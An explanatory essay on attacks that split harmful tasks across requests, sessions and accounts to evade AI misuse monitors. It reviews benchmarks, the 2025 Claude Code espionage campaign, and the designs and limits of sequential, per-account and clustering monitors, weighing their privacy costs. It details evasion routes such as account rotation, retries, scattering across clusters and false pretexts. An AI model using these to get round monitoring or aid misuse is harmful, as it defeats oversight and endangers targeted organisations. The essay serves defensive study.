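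Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much task splitting helps an attacker. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that leading models usually refuse and weaker models can't answer. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. When a weak model split up the questions, asked GPT-5 the parts and combined its answers, it got 50.6% right. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, since the weak model alone did about as well as chance.

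Putting each part of a task in a separate session helps the attacker further. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two harmful projects. The average success rate was 18.7% with everything in one prompt, 26% with the parts spread over one conversation, and 37.4% with each part in a new session. Splitting made little difference for two of the nine models.

### Why accurate scores are not enough

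Many providers use a monitor, a program that reads each request or each step of the agent and scores how suspicious it is. A gate then blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Suppose a harmful task needs three pieces of help, A, B and C. A service has a million ordinary users, and 1% of them ask for each piece, independently of whether they ask for the other pieces. It also has ten attackers, who each ask for all three.

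| Requests from one account | Ordinary users | Attackers | Chance that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| A and B | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| A, B and C | 1 | 10 | 91% |

If ten attackers and 10,000 ordinary users request A, a perfect monitor that sees only that request should give it a 0.1% chance of coming from an attacker. That score is correct but useless for stopping the attack, because blocking the ten attackers at that point would also mean refusing the 10,000 ordinary users. A gate that scores requests separately accepts any combination of requests that it accepts individually, so if it answers A, B and C for three different people, it also answers all three for one person.

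A check on the whole account does much better in this example, but only because the example treats ordinary users' requests as independent, when real users' interests are related. If a tenth of the ordinary users who ask for A also ask for B, and a tenth of those ask for C, then 100 ordinary users ask for all three, and only 9% of flagged accounts belong to attackers. If each attacker uses a separate account for each piece, each account makes only one of the requests, as in the first row of the table.

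### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected attackers using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

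The attackers' software split each intrusion into technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses, checking login details and extracting data, and gave them to Claude agents without the wider context. Each job looked legitimate in isolation. The software tracked progress and combined the results from many sessions. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

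The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, so the incident doesn't show how well splitting the task would have worked on its own.

Anthropic eventually detected the attackers through their sustained activity. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second, according to the company. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, using Claude to analyse much of the data. It banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

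Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) write in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate agent sessions. Anthropic's report does not explain how its investigators matched the sessions or how the attackers divided the work among accounts. It does show that a provider can trace and ban a group of accounts after they have been misused. However, the investigation came too late to prevent every intrusion, and a slower campaign might have lasted longer. Anthropic has since begun prototyping systems to detect such attacks earlier.

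### Reading one conversation as it grows

A sequential monitor rereads the conversation as each message arrives, so it can detect when a fifth request completes a harmful task begun in the first four. Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues (2025) studied this defence in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. Their agent tasks include 582 harmful projects, each split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 ordinary projects for comparison. They found that sequential monitors worked well even when run on cheap models, but harmful projects were harder to recognise when unrelated requests were mixed in.

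*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reused those projects to compare monitors. A language model played the agent and invented the results of its tool calls. Each monitor could flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations. The last column of the table shows how often the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. Each column uses the threshold that gives the best result for the measure it reports.

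| Monitor | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's current message | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Reads everything, judges the requests together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Reads everything, judges the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Extracts suspicious passages, then judges those | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Reading the whole conversation helps, but 78.4% is surprisingly good for a monitor that sees only one message. This is probably because most of these conversations contain a step that is harmful by itself. In one, the agent logs into a company's employee portal with stolen passwords. The model that labelled the data found at least one such step in 1,059 of the 1,164 harmful conversations. A single-message monitor would therefore do worse than this benchmark suggests against an attack made up entirely of harmless-looking steps.

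Pramod and colleagues examined 21 badly timed flags and found that 18 came too early, during preparation such as drafting a deceptive email that the agent had not yet sent. Two were on steps that were already harmful, and one had no good reason. A provider might welcome a warning during preparation, so the timing scores may understate how useful the flags are. But the earlier a monitor acts, the less evidence it has that the user means harm.

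False alarms are the more serious problem. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are attacks. A monitor that catches 96 of them and flags 10% of the rest flags almost 100,000 harmless conversations, so about one in 1,000 flagged conversations is an attack. A 2% limit on false alarms would be more practical, but with Gemma 4 as the monitor, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type had no usable threshold at that level.

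Monitors also flagged conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The monitor that judges requests together flagged 82–99% of these conversations on nine of the ten models, while monitors that judge the agent's actions flagged 28–48% on most models. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because no harm followed, though a provider looking for repeat offenders might want some of them.

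Pramod and colleagues inserted unrelated, harmless requests between harmful ones, with a 50% chance of an insertion at each gap. This lowered the share of harmful conversations flagged by only 1 to 5 percentage points, a smaller effect than the 2025 study might suggest. However, the monitor in this test could still see the whole conversation.

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each message needs much more computation as the conversation gets longer. Over 30 messages, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages, compared with 30 for a monitor that reads each message once. Using a small model can offset some of this. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the sequential monitor ranked a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one 94% of the time, compared with 96% for a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family.

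### Remembering one user's sessions

A sequential monitor loses its evidence when the user opens a new conversation, much as a session policy restarts its count. Keeping a record for each account preserves that evidence. In Isak and Dressman's system, Magnet, experts list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads the agent's outputs and marks which components they contain. Magnet adds these components to the user's record, counting repeated ones once. It then calculates a derived attribute, the fraction of each attack's components that the record contains, and flags the user when any fraction reaches a single set limit.

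They tested three methods on 336 simulated histories.

| Method | Attackers caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Judge the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

The test set had a balanced mix of attackers and harmless users, so a much smaller share of flags would be correct on a real service, where attackers are rarer. Magnet also recognises only attacks that an expert has listed. Its record never shrinks, so a harmless user could collect components over years of varied work, just as a long session collects taint.

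Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested a method that needs no such list. It keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests and has a language model judge them together. If it kept only the latest requests, a user could more easily defeat it by sending harmless ones to push the harmful ones out. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the chance of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one rose from 71% when it judged single requests to 86% when it judged users by their saved requests. A smaller model trained for the task improved only from 76% to 79%.

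Adding harmless requests still caused many more false alarms with every judge tested. The comparison was deliberately hard because the harmless users also asked about biology, so the monitor couldn't identify attackers by subject alone. Heavy use makes the problem worse. If a scorer wrongly marks 5% of harmless requests as suspicious, an ordinary user with 400 requests will have about 20 marked suspicious, which may be more than a careful attacker has.

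### Grouping requests from many accounts

An attacker can get around a record kept for each user by splitting a task over several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built attacks that spread cybersecurity exercises over separate accounts. At modest false-alarm rates, a standard monitor caught almost every attack split within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over accounts. The attacks spread over accounts could also take more than twice as many actions before the monitor noticed them.

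Their alternative is an online stateful monitor, which groups related requests while the service is running. It handles each new request in four steps:

1. It scores the request. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the request with its conversation and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. It embeds the request. Another model turns the text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
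3. It clusters the request. The system compares the list with the centre of each existing cluster. The request joins the nearest cluster if it is similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, whichever accounts they came from, and removes duplicates.
4. It escalates if necessary. If the request is fairly suspicious by itself, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to allow the request.

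Suppose the standard monitor refuses requests that score above 0.8, and a cluster needs a review when its five highest scores add up to more than 2. Five accounts each send a related request that scores 0.45. Each request passes on its own, but the total is 2.25, so the fifth triggers a review. The real system also requires several of the scores to exceed a minimum.

The method is fast because the system compares each request with the cluster centres instead of with every earlier conversation. For about 99% of requests, it added almost no delay beyond the standard monitor's. The extra delay mainly affected the remaining 1%, where the second model had to read several conversations.

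Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested the system on simulated traffic, hiding 50 distributed attack tasks among harmless conversations from coding agents and web chats. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. These results and the 20% figure come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Standard monitor: campaigns caught | False alarms | Stateful monitor: campaigns caught | False alarms |
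|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.0% | 2.72% | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | 55% | 1.47% | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100, more sensitive settings | 85.0% | 9.01% | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor also caught campaigns about 30% earlier. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, one measure of delay fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. This measure counts a missed campaign at its full length, so part of the drop comes from catching more campaigns rather than catching the same ones sooner.

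Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this clearly because its rows use different false-alarm rates, but they report that the monitor performs much better with 10 harmless conversations per harmful one than with 100. A large commercial service presumably has far more than 100, so the monitor could perform considerably worse there. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, it would interrupt 14,700 of every million harmless conversations.

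Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked, and they found two weaknesses. An attack could scatter over neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and ambiguous requests could remain in a cluster too long and cause false alarms. In response, the developers made the monitor consult several related clusters and changed how it selects evidence. The monitor also unexpectedly helped catch ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, because the testers reused variants of them across accounts.

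### What a request log cannot show

Clustering works when an attack's requests resemble one another and differ from other traffic. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined a harder case, in which ordinary users make the same requests as the attacker and the provider can't link the attacker's accounts.

A service's log might show requests for A, B and C from three accounts. The accounts may belong to three strangers, or to one person who combines the answers on a private computer. The log is identical in both cases, so any monitor that uses only the log must make the same decisions in both, however capable its model is. Letting the monitor read the draft answers doesn't help, because they are also identical.

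The provider can still stop such attacks by refusing innocent people. Suppose that for each attack, 10 ordinary users ask for A, 20 for B and 50 for C. If nothing distinguishes the attacker, the cheapest certain defence is to refuse all 11 requests for A. Tossing a coin to decide whether to refuse them all stops half the attacks, at an average cost of five innocent refusals. For an attacker who gets one attempt, Sun and colleagues prove that the lowest possible success rate is

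1 − b/d,

where b is the average number of innocent requests refused and d is the number that the provider would have to refuse to stop every attack. Here d is 10. Across their 91 test tasks, with 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces, d is 1,998. Even an ideal monitor would therefore have to refuse 17.5% of those innocent requests to stop every attack.

The one case that favours the provider is when ordinary users have long-standing accounts and attackers use new ones, because the provider can then treat new accounts with more suspicion. Allowing retries removes this advantage. A request with a 30% chance of getting through has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, an attacker that learned only from which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach.

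Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies, including a version of the clustering monitor. None stopped the attacks while refusing at most 1% of innocent requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated requests. The traffic differed from that in Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' experiment, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues hid attacks among ordinary coding and web conversations, whereas Sun and colleagues chose tasks for which every piece had at least ten similar innocent requests. Traffic on a real service probably falls somewhere between the two, depending on how often ordinary users ask for the pieces of an attack, which neither experiment measured.

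### The price of linking users

A sequential monitor needs only the current conversation. An account-level monitor needs the user's history, and a cross-account monitor has to store and compare conversations from unrelated users. When Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' system judges a new request, it shows a language model excerpts from other people's conversations that it has selected as suspicious. An innocent user's excerpt could still be included, and it could contain private code, health details or anything else the user typed. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism, which is fair even when no person reads the text.

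Better identity checks would make it harder to rotate accounts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest stronger payment or identity verification, and point to the rules that require banks to know their customers. Those checks would also take anonymity away from people with good reasons for it, such as a journalist's source or someone hiding from a violent partner.

Grouping users can also lead to accusations by association. Suppose 50 students receive the same cybersecurity exercise. Their requests are similar, moderately suspicious and from different accounts, so they may be grouped into one cluster. The model that reviews clusters has instructions to treat repetition across sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one. It also has instructions not to refuse a request merely for mentioning such an exercise, but according to the same instructions, the test policy can block legitimate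 defensive work. A student would find it hard to challenge the decision, because much of the evidence would be other people's private conversations.

The harm done by a mistaken flag therefore depends on the penalty. The clustering monitor refuses one request, so a mistake may set a student back an afternoon. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues' design also blocks a flagged user's later requests, so a mistake could leave a business without a tool it depends on.

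Even a provider that links requests from all its users sees only the part of an attack that uses its own models. If a task has five pieces, an attacker could get two from one company, two from another and the last from a model on a private computer, so neither company would see more than two. Banks have a similar problem when a customer splits cash among them, although the law on structuring can still punish the customer for doing so to avoid reporting requirements. Anthropic could see only the espionage group's use of Claude. Providers could close some of this gap by sharing their records, but that would expose each user's conversations to more companies.

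### Whether to accept the costs

The argument for linking requests is that monitors that check one request at a time can't solve the problem, however accurate they become. Linking can be useful even if a perfect attacker could evade it. The espionage group drew attention with its sustained activity, and the testers reused their methods across accounts. Attackers who have to open new accounts and change their approach lose time and money, while most ordinary users would notice no delay.

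However, the most capable attackers are the most likely to evade the system, while harmless users lose privacy and face false alarms every day. Most of the evidence that the system helps comes from simulations. Anthropic's investigation succeeded, but it began with an attack that was already conspicuous, so it is weak evidence for storing and comparing everyone's conversations.

Keeping a record within one account is easier to justify than linking strangers' conversations, because it involves only that user's conversations and still catches many more attacks than judging each session separately. Linking strangers' conversations seems defensible for a short list of severe harms, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or help with biological weapons, if the provider deletes excerpts quickly and has a person review the evidence before banning anyone. That review would be expensive at the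 false-alarm rates in the experiments. Checking 14,700 false alarms per million conversations would take 1,225 hours at five minutes each, so a provider would probably have to set a much stricter threshold and miss more campaigns.
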